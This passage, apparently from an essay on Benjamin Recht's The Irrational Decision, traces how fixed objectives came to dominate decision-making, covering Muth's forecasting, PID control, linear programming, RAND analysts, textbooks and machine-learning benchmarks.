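Businesses liked the paint factory's method of updating its sales forecasts because it was cheap and fairly accurate. In 1960 Muth asked what kind of sales would make it the best possible method, and found that it is best when sales have an underlying level that moves in permanent random steps, plus random noise that lasts only one period. Like Kalman in his inverse problem, Muth started from a solution and looked for the problem it solved. Klein calls the general shift a "modeling-strategy turn", in which researchers paid more attention to the properties of their models and less to the things they were modelling.

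Satisficing is usually easier than optimising, so ease of calculation can't be the whole explanation. But satisficing lacks a single correct answer. A mathematician can prove that a method finds the minimum of any quadratic cost, and both a paint manufacturer and a rocket engineer can use the theorem, provided each supplies the costs. It is much harder to prove something general about a search whose standard changes as it proceeds. The theorem is general because it leaves the objective to the user, which helps to explain why the objective came from outside as well as why it had a convenient form.

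This explanation fits control theory and the later history of macroeconomics well. It fits process control, the branch of engineering that keeps factories and refineries running, much less well. Most control loops in use are simple feedback loops, as manifoldfr, a blog on mathematics, notes. The usual kind is called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. With e for the error, the controller's output is

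u = a·e + b·∫e dt + c·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The simple thermostat that held a house at 19.5°C instead of 20°C used only the first term. The house needed 5 kilowatts to stay at 20°C, but the thermostat could supply that much only when the house was half a degree too cold. The second term keeps increasing the heat until the error disappears, and can then supply the 5 kilowatts by itself.

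An engineer can choose a, b and c without a performance index. In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a method for choosing them by experimenting on the plant itself. For a controller with only the first term, the engineer raises a until the temperature swings steadily up and down, then halves a. Each swing should then be about a quarter the size of the last. *Maximum Principles* (Recht, 2026) contrasts PID with optimal control. In PID the engineer tunes a controller whose form is fixed, whereas in optimal control he has to fit his problem into one of a fixed set of problem types.

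Process engineers knew about optimisation, because refineries used linear programming to blend fuel. But a tank often just has to stay at the right temperature, which doesn't require an exact solution, and modelling every tank to find the best response would cost more than it gained.

### Whether computers mattered

Computers are central to Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026). According to the abstract of his talk for NYU's *CDS Colloquium* (2026), the mathematical tools behind the decision-making machines of the 1940s became the basis of a new definition of rationality. Rushton's *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision* treats the book as a history of computing, organised around the questions that people thought computers could answer better than they could.

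Kun doubts the computer's role. He points to the decisions that Recht criticises, such as closing schools during the pandemic or "nudging" people towards better choices, and found no evidence in the book that the people who dreamed of a computerised society were directly connected to the officials and economists who made these decisions.

The dates only partly support Kun on the origins of the practice. Dantzig said that planners couldn't comfortably rely on digital computers for complex linear programs until 1955, eight years after he introduced the method. But his team had designed its procedures for machines it expected to have. Computers could therefore have influenced the work before they arrived, and researchers could test this by looking for plans and budgets from the 1940s that mention future machines.

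Computers probably did more to make the practice last. *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, Dan Davies's review of Recht's book, emphasises a loop between optimisation and chip design. In the 1980s, designers simplified chips into standard parts and used a program to arrange them. The program tried random changes, kept those that improved the layout, and sometimes accepted one that made it worse to avoid getting stuck. Better layouts gave faster chips, which could run larger searches. Unlike the diet problem, this loop depends on computers.

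Process control supports the same conclusion. From the late 1970s, refineries began to install controllers that predict how a plant will behave and repeatedly minimise a performance index. These controllers usually adjust the set points of the older PID loops, which stay in place. Engineers who had managed without an index adopted one when computers could recalculate the solution every few minutes, but only for the parts of the plant with trade-offs worth making.

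### Experts who said they were neutral

Robbins's division between the economist and the people whose ends the economist studies came before the other developments, and it best explains the default in economics. It also gave planners a political defence in the United States, where many people associated planning with fascism and communism. In 1960 Dantzig told a conference that planning had once relied on the assumption that those in authority were wise enough to decide, but that stated objectives, better data and computers had made it a scientific task. He overstated the change, since somebody in authority still had to approve the objective.

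The division between choosing an objective and optimizing it didn't depend on the idea that experts should be neutral about values. Kantorovich took the proportions in the state plan as given because the state had set them, and he needed no theory about experts and values to do so. At RAND, Hitch and McKean said that analysts had to help choose the criterion.

Historians disagree about how typical such doubts were. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for a formal theory of rationality that would apply to everything from nuclear war to the sale of a used car. One of its examples is the RAND analyst Merrill Flood, who studied his own haggling over a second-hand Buick. By the early 1950s Flood doubted that game theory was useful for anything beyond trivial games, but he and his colleagues kept looking for a formal theory. William Thomas's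 *Rational Action* (2015) argues that the analysts were less naive than their critics suppose. Morse and Kimball's account of their own work, in which the executive weighs politics and morale alongside the numbers, supports Thomas's view.

The two books disagree less than this suggests. The contents page of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* lists a chapter on the "bounded rationality" of operations research, and Klein describes many analysts who knew that their clients' data and computers were inadequate. Both accounts could be right if analysts used more judgement in their work than in their theories. To find out, a historian would have to compare the published methods with letters, drafts and minutes of meetings with clients. If these records show analysts and officers arguing over what to measure, then the analysts acted as neutral experts mainly in public.

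### Teaching and scoring

The theories reached students more easily than the judgement did. The Air Force contract committed Carnegie to training people in linear programming for government and industry. Charnes and Cooper turned their lectures into standard textbooks and eventually advised more than 100 companies and agencies. A student who learned from these books could solve a problem without ever having to persuade a refinery manager to say what he wanted.

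Kyunghyun Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, describes this effect on his own thinking. After years of training predictors to minimise an average loss, the machine learning researcher found himself looking for a measurable objective and then for a systematic way to optimise it. Cho's account is also a recollection, by someone who later came to question the habit. Old examination papers would be better evidence because they would show how often teachers asked students to choose an objective instead of giving them one.

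The way machine learning researchers judge each other's work also favours fixed objectives. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell's review of Recht's book, describes how researchers share a dataset, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and agree on a task and a score. The program that labels the most photographs correctly wins. This makes progress easy to see, but a researcher who thinks the score measures the wrong thing can't show that by scoring higher. Davies similarly argues that in optimisation generally, once people have agreed on a measure of success, any decision that differs from the optimiser's looks like a mistake.

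This explains why the practice lasted better than it explains why the practice began, and it fits recent AI particularly well. The early problem solvers had no common score to maximise, although the military paid for much of their work too. People can now ask language models for advice in ordinary, ambiguous language, without writing down an objective function. *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (Recht, 2026) calls this a strange turn, because early mathematicians had tried to remove ambiguity from decisions. But developers still need numerical measures to optimise when they train the models, and they still compare the models on benchmarks.
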